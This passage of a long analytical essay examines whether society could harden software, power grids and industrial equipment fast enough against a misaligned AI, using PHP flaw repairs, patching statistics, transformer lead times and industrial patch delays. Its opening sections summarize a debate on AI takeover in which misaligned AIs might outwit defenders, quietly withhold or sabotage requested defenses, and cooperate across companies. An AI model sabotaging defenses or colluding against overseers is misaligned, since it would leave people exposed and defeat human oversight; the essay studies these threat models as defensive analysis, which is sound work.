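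In the chatbot example, the defense was missing even though it would have been software and needed no factory or clinical trial. A shorter defense cycle achieves little when nobody has started one. Colonial Pipeline likewise bought its backup generators only after a hurricane season had shut it down. But people do sometimes prepare first, as nuclear regulators did when they required containment buildings before any American reactor had suffered a major accident. A few examples chosen by either side cannot establish how often this happens.

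### A six-month lag

Kokotajlo fears that even a trustworthy rival would be too far behind if its AI trailed by six months, because the stronger AI might think of an attack that the defenders had not considered or find a way to undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

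Davidson thinks that a six-month lag would be fine, since installing physical infrastructure widely takes years and so would an AI takeover. Some arithmetic shows when this is right. Let an attacker need *A* months of physical preparation, let defenders need *C* months to install their protections, and let the defenders start *L* months later. They finish first if

*L* + *C* < *A*.

If the attacker needs 48 months (*A*), installation takes 36 months (*C*) and the lag is 6 months (*L*), the defenders finish in month 42, six months before the attacker. If the attacker instead has a fast lever that takes 3 months, the defenders finish far too late, and would do so even without the lag. With a 36-month installation, a 6-month lag changes the result only if the attacker needs between 36 and 42 months. Davidson is right that the lag seldom decides the race, but against the fast lever the defenders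 can succeed only by starting well before the attacker does.

This treats the lag purely as a delay, whereas Kokotajlo also worries about being outwitted. How much weaker a six-month lag makes an AI depends on how AI ability grows. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower. If ability doubles every six months, a follower six months behind always has half the leader's ability, by whatever measure is doubling. Faster-than-exponential growth widens the ratio. Suppose ability is inversely proportional to the time left before some breakthrough. A year before it, the leader is 1.5 times as able as the follower, but a month before it, 7 times. In the worst case, a single leap lets the leader make every other improvement before anyone else can. Buterin's reliance on the second-strongest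 AI is therefore reasonable if growth is exponential, but much less so if it is faster than that.

Kokotajlo also doubts that defenses would be enough even if they were ready in time. He accepts that hardening might prevent an instant, total defeat, but not that it would win the war that followed. Even with a power grid and network that a superintelligence could not hack, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

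### What each side would have to show

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of a few pages, running to 2035. It would describe the preparations people could begin now, where events depart from *AI 2027*, and how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over even though corporate and political leaders trust them. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble making the dates work. For example, Buterin wants people to have personal AI advisers to protect them from manipulation, but Kokotajlo suspects that nobody could build these until 2028, when the leading AI might already be working against anyone who tried.

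The demand is fair because Buterin's case depends on who installs the defenses and when. He would have to show that real buildings can approach his 18-fold cut at about 90 percent coverage, and that most of the work could be finished before a misaligned AI was strong enough to interfere. He would need a trustworthy AI close behind the leader for any work left until later.

For their part, Kokotajlo and Demski would have to show that an AI could withhold or sabotage defenses without alarming the people who asked for them, even when the defenses are simple enough for those people to test themselves. They also need a reason to think that nearly all AIs from different companies would be misaligned and would cooperate. Similar training is a reason to expect similar faults, but AIs with the same fault could still be rivals.

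Kapoor and colleagues would have to show that institutions can reform before a disaster forces them to, and that slow organizations would hold back an AI that acts without their permission.

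## How quickly software flaws are fixed in practice

The argument from slow defense depends on the assumption that AI can greatly shorten the software cycle, because defending software is mostly intellectual work. The repair in 2026 of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, is a useful test of this assumption because AI helped to expose the flaws and most of the dates are public.

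### From discovery to installation

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the account given by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language. Outside auditors noticed one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to add-ons that other people maintain. The security team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

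The security firm Calif then built a working attack with some help from AI, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). A Calif researcher reported both flaws on August 11, 2026, and they became the security staff's top priority. The patches came out on October 21.

| Step | When | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An audit in 2024 | The flaws were more than a decade old |
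| Triage (deciding how serious a flaw is) | 2024 to August 11, 2026 | More than 19 months |
| Writing, testing and packaging the patches | August 11 to October 21 | 71 days |
| Public disclosure and release | October 21 | One day, brought forward from the next |
| Installation | From October 21 | From almost no time to several weeks, and never on some machines |

The longest delay came before anyone had shown how dangerous the flaw was. AI helped end that delay, since a working attack settled the argument about whether to act. But the repair still took 71 days, even though it was a top priority.

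For most of that time the foundation kept the flaws secret. It gave the patches in advance to distributors, the organizations that package PHP for their own users, so that those users could update as soon as the news was out. The secrecy broke down in the last two days, when rumors spread on social media and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The foundation also says that one distributor, Chainguard, released the fixed version early. Attackers can compare a fixed version with the old one to see what changed, which shows them where to look for the flaws.

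Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to October 17. Defenders had a 67-day head start but took 71 days to release the patches. By the earlier formula, *C* − *h*, each website was exposed for four days plus however long its owner took to install them. This assumes attackers could succeed from October 17, which may be too early, since the foundation had found no working attack among those circulating on October 20.

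The result was better than the dates suggest. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 22 that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Whittaker wrote a week later that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The difficulty of the attack probably helped, and so did a crude temporary measure: companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and banks in Japan went offline too. Disconnecting a website ends its exposure at once, but its users lose the service, as they would in a successful attack.

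Many machines had no patch to install because the foundation repaired only versions 8.2 and later. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which used versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Owners of machines without a patch have to move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting the programs that depend on the old one.

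### Writing the patch

PHP was only one project, and its repair was unusually hard. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic has used its Claude models to look for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. In May 2026, the company reported that flaws of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch on average. But the people who maintain the projects had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, or 14 percent.

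The average presumably covers only completed repairs, so early in a project it understates how long repairs take. Suppose maintainers receive ten reports on the same day, then fix one after 14 days and the other nine after 100. On day 30 the average repair time is 14 days, because only one repair is complete, but by day 100 it is about 91 days.

Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. Most of the reports were still recent, and by convention whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Overloaded maintainers also slowed the patching.

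By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 flaws, or 12 percent of the total. The May figure covered only serious flaws, so the two percentages do not show whether patching had slowed.

The 12 percent understates what maintainers have done. Some fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to find the patches itself. Others have had little time, since some reports were only days old. The total also includes reports that may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and maintainers may choose not to fix a real flaw that an attacker could not normally reach. In notes to the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) adds that it removed many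 duplicate reports from the November totals. But even if maintainers had written twice as many patches as Anthropic knows of, three-quarters of the reports would still lack one.

Possible flaws also wait in a long queue before anyone contacts a maintainer. Claude had flagged 37,966 by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the pace.

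Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its browser, Firefox 150, while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source repair largely because the businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on a careful exchange of private reports. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many others the businesses left open. Still, both groups used Anthropic's AI, so the large difference in pace more likely comes from how people organize the repairs than from what the AI can do.

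It is less clear how well AI can write patches. The April 2026 Schneier on Security essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* expresses doubt that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair requires more understanding of the whole system and more testing. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, made a similar judgment in November. Still, the businesses' 2,100 repairs suggest that AI can write many patches. A flaw like the one in PHP, where every fix breaks something, is probably much harder to fix automatically than a simple coding mistake.

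### Installing it

Patches reach users fastest through automatic updates. A browser can download its own update and apply it when the user restarts it. With cloud software, the provider changes the program on its own servers and customers do nothing. In both cases one company decides for everyone, so the patch does not wait for thousands of separate approvals. But the 271 fixes Mozilla included in a release protected users only once the new version was running on their computers.

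Most organizations have to update a lot of their software themselves. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports on the telecom company Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which included patching at some 13,000 organizations. The study looked at flaws that the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had listed as already being used by criminals or spies. Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

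These flaws are among the most urgent, so the figures count against the idea that software defense takes days. The figures also mostly predate the surge in AI-found flaws, because the study's incidents end in October 2025. Verizon blames the decline on the growing number of flaws.

The security company Qualys supplied some of the underlying data. Abbasi, in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts "instances", apparently meaning one flaw on one system, and finds a median of 9 days from detection to repair, the same as before. The two medians can both be right. If a company patches 60 of its 100 computers within 9 days and the last one on day 43, the median computer is patched within 9 days, but the company takes 43 days to finish. Which figure matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who hits computers at random finds fewer victims after day 9, but an attacker who wants to enter that particular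 company needs only one unpatched computer and has until day 43.

In Abbasi's data, repair work also grew faster than organizations' capacity to do it. Instances of the flaws on CISA's list rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year, and the share still open 28 days after a flaw joined the list rose from 27 to 35 percent. By these figures, organizations had closed about 343 million instances by day 28, nearly 60 percent more than the roughly 216 million of the year before. About 9 percent of instances, or 47 million, had no foreseeable repair. Qualys sells tools for managing this work, and Abbasi recommends more automation, but the counts do not depend on that recommendation.

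The number of patches has kept growing. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, Microsoft released more than 600 fixes in July 2026, a record.

### Attacks that come before the patch

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, tracks "time to exploit", the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025.

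The figure is negative when attacks that begin before a patch exists, known as zero-day attacks, outweigh the later ones. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes it to mean that exploitation routinely starts before the patch. An average cannot show that alone. Suppose attackers use two flaws 75 days before the patch and eight flaws 10 days after it. The average is

(2 × (−75) + 8 × 10)/10 = −7 days,

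although the patch came first in eight cases out of ten. Better evidence for Kutscher's reading is that the three flaws Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days.

The average leaves out every flaw that attackers never use. It also counts a flaw the same whether it had one early victim or ten thousand, so it is a poor measure of how much damage a prompt patch could still prevent. At least two groups were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more started afterward. Installing the patch at once would have protected users against those three.

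Attackers who start work only after a flaw is disclosed are getting faster, though. Axios cites a researcher whose team saw an attacker build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. An organization that takes 43 days to patch would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

A patch does not remove an intruder who is already in the system. Kutscher describes malicious software that remained on network equipment for almost 400 days and routinely survived standard cleanup. The hardening cycle comes too late for victims of a zero-day attack, who have to begin a restoration cycle.

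### Three-day deadlines

Governments have begun to set shorter limits. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that ranks flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them control of the system. If all four are true, a federal agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* quotes an analyst who compares the three-day limit with 14 days under the previous directive.

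CISA hopes to make faster fixes possible by letting agencies delay less urgent work. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait until the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules.

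A deadline of this kind can shorten the time a patch waits for a meeting or a maintenance day, but not the time before the patch exists, which was 71 days for PHP.

### The cost of haste

Large organizations test patches because an update can break the system it is meant to protect. This happened at the National Security Agency (NSA), the U.S. electronic intelligence service, on November 17, 2026, when an internal network for classified communications failed. The agency cited scheduled routine maintenance, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patching after the PHP alert had kept some systems from restarting properly. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that multiple sources gave the same explanation.

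The agency told employees to stagger their arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network, Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. A source told Matishak that classified national security work continued. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by November 20. The outage came 27 days after the PHP patches were released, much longer than the three days set by the three-day rule, so taking more time does not guarantee a safe installation.

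Other outages that month are weaker evidence, because none of the companies involved attributed its outage to a security patch. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Apple blamed an internal update, JPMorgan Chase a software bug, and Microsoft a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. The government said that it had no sign of a link between the outages. Microsoft's outage does illustrate a weakness of the best case, in which one company updates a service for everyone. A mistake can also reach everyone, and Microsoft's defect had gone unnoticed for months.

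Former security officials have warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). How long to test a patch depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose that installing a patch untested has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage, that testing lowers this to 0.2 percent, and that a successful attack would do ten times as much damage as the outage. If the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 500 per day, testing is worth a delay of up to 0.9 days. If it is 1 in 5,000, the limit rises to 9 days. This supports CISA's decision to set deadlines by risk instead of requiring every flaw to be fixed quickly.

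An AI that reliably tested patches in a copy of the system, a possibility raised in the Schneier essay, could remove most of the delay in patching without adding to the risk of an outage.

### How much of the advantage remains

The published figures cannot simply be added together, because they measure different parts of the cycle and different sets of flaws.

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
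|---|---|---|---|
| Average for serious flaws (Anthropic) | Apparently the report to the maintainer | Patch written | 2 weeks |
| Verizon's median (Help Net Security) | Organization detects the flaw | Organization has fully fixed it | 43 days |
| Qualys's median (Abbasi) | Detection of one instance | Repair of that instance | 9 days |
| Mandiant's average (Kutscher) | Patch released | First known attack | −7 days |

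Even so, a rough example shows how much the software advantage shrinks. Adding PHP's 71 days from report to patch to Verizon's median of 43 days for installation gives a cycle of 114 days. A two-year physical cycle is about 6 times as long as that, compared with 73 times as long as the 10-day software cycle in the earlier example. With a 1 in 500 chance of a successful attack each day, the risk over 114 days is 20 percent, still far below the 77 percent over two years. If AI cut the time from report to patch to 7 days and installation time stayed the same, the cycle would be 50 days and the risk about 10 percent. The cycle would return to 10 days, and the risk to 2 percent, only if organizations also installed the patch within three days.

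The premise that software defense is mostly intellectual work therefore holds best for companies that own their code and control its updates. Elsewhere, review, approval and scheduling take up much of the cycle. Organizations could eliminate most of this delay by changing how they work, whereas shortening the wait for a transformer involves manufacturing and moving heavy equipment. This advantage is smaller for plant controllers and flaws in chips, and it does not extend to software that nobody maintains.

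Better measurements could show how large the advantage is. The most useful measurement would track every machine with a given flaw from the day defenders learned of it until 50, 90 and 99 percent were safe, and count the machines that never got a patch. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* already does part of this by recording the day a scan first finds a PHP service running a fixed version. Such scans miss machines not on the public internet, and a fixed service can look vulnerable if a distributor has added the fix to an older release without changing the version number. To measure how long patches take to write, Anthropic could group its reports by month and publish the share patched after 90 days. This would avoid the bias in an average of completed repairs, which leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed.

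Researchers would also need to know how often patches cause outages, and whether patches installed within three days cause more outages than those installed after a month. Agencies complying with CISA's new deadline could provide the first large comparison if they record failed updates as well as prompt ones.

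## How long it takes to replace a grid transformer

A utility that orders a large power transformer spends much of the cycle waiting for a place in a factory's schedule, just as organizations spend much of a patch cycle waiting for approvals and maintenance days. In 2025 the whole process averaged more than two years in the United States. But when grids have lost transformers, most customers have had power again long before a new transformer could have arrived.

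### What the machine does

A power line loses energy as heat, and the loss grows with the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold lets the line carry the same power with a tenth of the current, so it loses a hundredth as much energy. Power stations therefore use transformers called generator step-up units to raise the voltage, and substations nearer the customers use other transformers to lower it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), power stations generally produce electricity at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts, and long-distance lines carry it at 115 to 765 kilovolts.

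The department counts a transformer as large if its capacity is at least 100 megavolt-amperes, roughly enough for the average demand of 80,000 American homes. The heaviest on its list has a capacity of 750 megavolt-amperes, weighs about 410 tons and cost around $7.5 million in 2011.

Utilities usually cannot swap one large transformer for another, because voltage, capacity or dimensions differ from site to site. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 units of each design, an estimate the department was still using in 2026 (Pereira, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*), so they have little reason to build units before anyone orders them.

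### From specification to connection

The utility first writes a specification that covers the space available, the transformer's voltages and capacity, and how it must behave when something goes wrong on the grid. Manufacturers then bid, and the winner produces detailed drawings, which the utility checks and approves.

Workers build the core by cutting and stacking thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals make it easy to magnetize in one direction. They wind insulated copper into coils that fit around the core. Alternating current in one coil keeps reversing the core's magnetism, which produces a voltage in the other coil. The voltage in each coil is proportional to its number of turns. Skilled workers do much of the winding by hand, and a small fault in the insulation can destroy the finished transformer. Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton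 machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) notes that manufacturers still make these transformers largely as they did when the technology was new.

The insulation is mostly paper and pressed board, which absorb moisture from the air, and damp insulation can fail. Workers therefore heat the assembled core and coils under vacuum to draw the water out. Faster thinking barely shortens this step, because water takes time to leave thick insulation. They then put the assembly in a steel tank, fill the tank with oil to insulate and cool it, and test the transformer at voltages higher than it should meet in normal use. If it fails, they may have to take it apart and dry it again.

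Before transport, crews usually drain the transformer's oil and remove its outer fittings. The heaviest units still need special rail cars or trailers, and planners have to find a route whose bridges can bear the load. At the substation, another crew refits the parts, refills the tank and repeats some of the tests before connecting the transformer to the grid.

### Work and waiting

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie publishes some of the most widely quoted transformer lead times. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* (Chopra and Boucher) puts the average at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. *Mind the gap* (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske) gives an average of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, down 10 weeks from the previous quarter, and 143 weeks for generator step-up units. *Transformers in 2026*,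 an article about the same survey in the trade magazine POWER, gives 144 weeks for generator step-up units.

More recent figures are less systematic. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), an interview with the head of the manufacturer Hitachi Energy, gives waits of up to 40 months. Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) reports queues of up to four years for some high-capacity units. Both figures are maximums, so they do not show that the average wait has risen since 2025. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives minimum waits of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest.

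Government figures fall in the same range. NIAC, a council that advises the U.S. president on infrastructure, put waits at two to four years in its draft *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024). Alimento (2026) adds in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* that some utilities order five years ahead, though they may not need the transformers any sooner.

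Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that transformer lead times quadrupled in four years, from about six months to more than two years. This popular figure probably applies to distribution transformers, the much smaller units on poles and in neighborhood boxes. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* reports a fourfold rise, to two years, for those units. Their lead times have since fallen a great deal, to an average of 30 weeks in mid-2025 from a peak of more than 100 in 2023, according to Cuthrell (2025) in *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. For power transformers, Wood Mackenzie's figures imply that lead times rose about 2.6-fold between 2021 and 2025 and have improved much less since.

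A transformer's lead time includes both the wait before work starts and the work itself. Comparing 2025 with 2021 gives a rough estimate of each. The average lead time was about 50 weeks in 2021, including any queue at the time, and 128 weeks in 2025. If the work takes no longer than it did in 2021, at least 78 of the 128 weeks were spent waiting for a factory slot or materials.

Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed by POWER, gives a similar estimate. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. That would leave 67 to 76 of the 128 weeks for drawings and waiting. Tarver may be optimistic, since he sells transformers and insists that there is no shortage. The largest units also probably take longer. Still, both estimates suggest that the work takes about a year, less than half of the lead time.

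In an emergency, a manufacturer can't skip the winding or the drying, but it can move one customer's order ahead of the others. A utility that urgently needs a single transformer might therefore get a new one in about a year, while ordinary customers wait two and a half years.

### Why factories do not catch up quickly

Transformer prices have risen by about 80 percent in five years, according to Reuters, but manufacturers can't easily increase production because the materials and skills they need are scarce. Only one American company makes grain-oriented electrical steel, so many manufacturers import the steel or finished cores. Manufacturers also have trouble finding people who can wind the coils. The United States imports about 80 percent of its power transformers, Cuthrell reports, and foreign factories have customers elsewhere too.

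Existing manufacturers also have a reason to be cautious about expanding. Chopra and Boucher write that a factory can take decades to break even, and that full order books and high margins already keep manufacturers profitable. A manufacturer that expands during a boom may have an idle factory when demand falls.

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new or larger North American factories since 2023, according to POWER. Hitachi Energy's $457 million plant in Virginia is due to open in 2028. An engineering consultant told Reuters that the current expansions were unlikely to close the US supply gap within five years, mainly because demand shows no sign of slowing.

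Forecasts for 2030 differ. Cuthrell reports that Wood Mackenzie expects the shortfall in power transformers to shrink from 30 percent in 2025 to 5 percent in 2030. Tuddenham reports that a Johns Hopkins University study projects enough transformers in 2030 if electricity demand grows modestly, but a shortfall of almost 15 percent if demand grows quickly, or about 25 percent if trade disruption also cuts the supply of materials.

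The difference may come partly from the method. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) estimates supply from the availability of copper, steel and other materials, because manufacturers keep much of their factory data private. Copper is the first material to limit supply, starting in 2027. The model assumes 1,030 tons of steel per 1,000 megavolt-amperes of conventional transformer capacity, but the Department of Energy's 410-ton machine weighs only about 550 tons per 1,000 megavolt-amperes in total, including the copper and oil. The model's average therefore probably reflects many smaller transformers, and its forecast may be a poor guide to the largest ones.

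The queue for transformers has grown more slowly than the shortfall in supply would suggest. With a 30 percent shortfall, factories deliver 70 transformers for every 100 that customers want. If the other 30 orders all joined the queue, it would grow by 30/70 of a year's production, or about 22 weeks, every year. But the average wait rose only from 120 weeks in 2024 to 128 in mid-2025, and it was falling by then. Many buyers presumably cancel or postpone their orders, or refurbish old machines instead. If so, some of them may come back when waits get shorter, which would slow the recovery.

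### Data centers in the queue

Data centers, many of them built for AI, compete with utilities for some of the same equipment. A new center may need its own substation, and some developers also buy transformers for on-site power plants because a grid connection would take too long. Reuters reported that South Korea's LS Electric has a contract to deliver $312 million of very high-voltage transformers to a U.S. utility from 2027 to 2029, all for a single data center.

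It is less clear how much of the shortage data centers cause. Tuddenham reports that they could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall that the Johns Hopkins study predicts, but the study also covers other equipment, such as backup power supplies. Boucher and colleagues link data centers mainly to demand for distribution transformers, switchgear and wire. They attribute the surge in demand for generator step-up units to renewable energy, since each new solar or wind farm needs its own unit. Data centers also add to that demand indirectly, because supplying them requires new power stations.

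Data centers will probably increase the pressure on transformer supply. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*, reports Wood Mackenzie's forecast that the US market for data-center electrical equipment could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030.

Even a one-time order can delay everyone behind it. Suppose factories deliver 100 large transformers a year and have 200 on order, so a new customer waits two years. If data-center developers order another 50, the next customer waits two and a half. Utilities also have to outbid well-funded developers who will pay extra for speed, according to Yury Dvorkin, the lead author of the Johns Hopkins study, in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026).

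Some buyers reserve factory slots before they have a project to use them. These reservations lengthen quoted lead times even though no machine has been ordered, but they may leave some spare capacity for an emergency. A government that needed transformers urgently could take over an unused slot more easily than a half-built machine designed for another buyer.

### Three cases of transformer loss

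Grid operators generally plan so that the system can lose any one large component without cutting customers off. After losing a transformer, they can order a new one, but they can also route power around the damage, repair the transformer, run nearby ones harder, or bring in a suitable unit from elsewhere, perhaps from a shared stock of spares.

In April 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power, which avoided a major blackout and kept the restoration time for customers close to zero. The substation was working again after 27 days because crews could repair the damaged transformers instead of waiting for 17 new ones.

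The fire at the North Hyde substation in west London, late on March 20, 2025, damaged a transformer beyond repair, but the outage was short. Roughly 70,000 homes and businesses lost power, and most had it back by the next morning. Heathrow Airport closed for most of that day, resumed some flights in the evening, and returned to full operation the day after. It could draw power from two other substations, but engineers needed hours to switch over its internal network and restart its systems safely. Replacing the transformer was a much longer job, but the airport did not have to wait for it.

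Britain's National Energy System Operator concluded that moisture in one of the transformer's insulated connections had most likely started the fire. A 2018 test had found signs of moisture there, but nobody completed the hardening in the almost seven years that followed. That was the slowest part of the cycle, as it was with the PHP flaw that auditors noticed long before anyone fixed it.

Repairs were much harder in Ukraine, because Russia attacked substations and power stations across the country and kept attacking while crews worked. After a major attack on November 23, 2022, almost 12 million customers had no power, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. Two days later the number was about 6 million. Rolling blackouts continued through much of the winter. Crews repaired some transformers, moved others and installed units donated by other countries. By April 2023, six months after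 the campaign began, Ukraine had enough electricity to resume exports, though it had not replaced everything it had lost. Shortages returned in 2024, after new attacks destroyed much of its generating capacity.

In all three cases, the grid still had working equipment, and people outside the damaged area could help. No modern country has lost most of its large transformers at once, so these cases cannot show how long recovery from such a loss would take.

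### What a two-year wait means for a blackout

The length of a blackout depends on how much capacity survives as well as on the lead time for replacements. Suppose a region has ten identical transformers that can each deliver 100 megawatts, and a steady demand of 700 megawatts. If it loses three, everyone still has power, but there is no reserve. If it loses five, the remaining 500 megawatts cover about 71 percent of demand, and rotating outages can give each customer about 17 hours of electricity a day. The region goes completely dark only if it loses all ten. Real networks are less flexible because the surviving transformers may not be where power is needed, but the same lead time can still mean no blackout, long rationing or a long blackout.

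The number of lost transformers also determines how much it helps to go to the front of the queue. Suppose that a unit takes 12 months to build and deliver, and that suitable factories can finish two a month if they put the emergency first. The *n*th replacement then arrives after

12 + (*n* − 1)/2

months. The first arrives after a year, the 25th after two years and the 100th after more than five. For one or two lost machines, a two-year lead time probably overstates the wait for an urgent replacement. For a hundred, it greatly understates the wait, unless other countries give up machines or manufacturers expand. Because the United States imports most of its power transformers, it could not put its own orders first simply by instructing domestic factories, and other countries might need the same machines.

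Even if power returns within a day, the grid has less spare capacity until the replacement transformer is running, so a second failure that it could once have absorbed may cut customers off. Against an attacker who strikes again during repairs, the exposure window lasts until crews have connected the new transformer.

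## How long industrial equipment takes to patch and to replace

Unlike a bullet or missile, an attack through a substation's computers can arrive from another continent in seconds. Such an attack goes through industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment in plants, pipelines and power stations. If it breaks a machine, the repair still takes as long as building and moving a new one.

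In a typical plant, sensors report temperature, pressure or speed to a controller, a small rugged computer that adjusts valves and motors to keep the readings where they should be. Companies replace office computers every few years, but they often keep a controller for 15 or 20 years, because the machinery it controls lasts for decades and changing the controller means stopping that machinery and testing it again.

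### Why the patch waits

Installing a patch usually means restarting the controller, which cannot run the plant while it restarts. Some plants have a second controller that takes over, but many others wait for a planned shutdown to install the patch. American nuclear power stations stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months, and a refinery may run its main units for four or five years between overhauls.

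The control system's supplier also has to confirm that the patch works with the rest of its software, and the plant's engineers will want to test it themselves. If the controller is part of a safety system, they may have to show again that the system stops the plant when it should. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, an opinion piece from mid-2026 by a security engineer who has worked on a factory floor, describes three harder cases. A patch can void a device's certification, and nobody can take a water-pumping station offline in a heat wave to test one. If the controller's maker went out of business in 2014, there may be no one left to write the patch.

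Figures on industrial patching mostly count flaws rather than days, but maintenance schedules allow an estimate of the wait. Let certification and testing take *m* months, and let planned shutdowns come every *s* months. A patch released at a random moment then waits on average

*m* + *s*/2

months, and at worst *m* + *s*. With three months of testing and a shutdown every two years, the average is 15 months and the worst case 27. Verizon's median for organizations in general was 43 days. An AI that did all the testing instantly would only bring the average down to 12 months, because the rest of the wait is for the shutdown.

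### Flaws with no patch

CISA issued 508 advisories about industrial systems in 2025, 20 percent more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which introduces the industrial-security company's yearly report, puts the share of such advisories with neither a patch nor any other remedy at 25 percent; another Dragos summary (2026) puts it at 26 percent. Dragos sells protection for industrial networks, so it benefits if vendors' advice looks poor, but anyone can check whether an advisory includes a patch.

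A missing patch matters less in industrial equipment than in an office. Dragos judged that only 3 percent of the flaws needed immediate action. Another 71 percent could wait for the next maintenance period or some other protection, and 27 percent were not worth fixing. One reason is that many older controllers carry out any properly formed command without checking who sent it. An intruder who can reach such a controller can send it commands without exploiting a flaw, so patching would not stop the intruder.

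Attackers also seem to use few of these flaws. EmberOT counted 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, and found confirmed attacks using only 29 of them, or 1.3 percent. The true number is probably higher, because many plants would not notice an attack. Dragos found adequate monitoring of the plant network in fewer than half of its assessments, and 30 percent of the incidents it investigated began with a malfunction that the staff could not explain. In several cases Dragos told a vendor that attackers were already using a flaw, then waited more than 90 days for the public warning while attacks continued elsewhere.

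### Protection without a patch

Since the patch may be a year away or may never come, plants depend heavily on measures that leave the flaw in place.

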